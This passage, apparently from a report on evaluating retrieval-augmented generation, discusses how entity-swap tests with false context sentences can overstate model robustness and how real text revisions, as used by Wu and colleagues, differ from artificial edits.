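Entity swaps can also make models look more robust than they are, because absurd answers mislead models less than plausible ones do. In Jeripity Venkata's test, one of the false sentences that failed to mislead Llama 4 Maverick named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BC as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) reports a related problem with artificial datasets, in which models often move away from the answer that the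 context supports. They rarely do so with text retrieved for real queries.

Real revisions can't replace entity swaps for testing how a model responds to a false answer, because Wu and colleagues kept only revisions that left the right answer in place. These revisions test whether a model can still find that answer after the text around it changes. Retraining BERT-like models on artificial edits also reduced how much real revisions hurt performance, in some cases by more than retraining on real revisions did.
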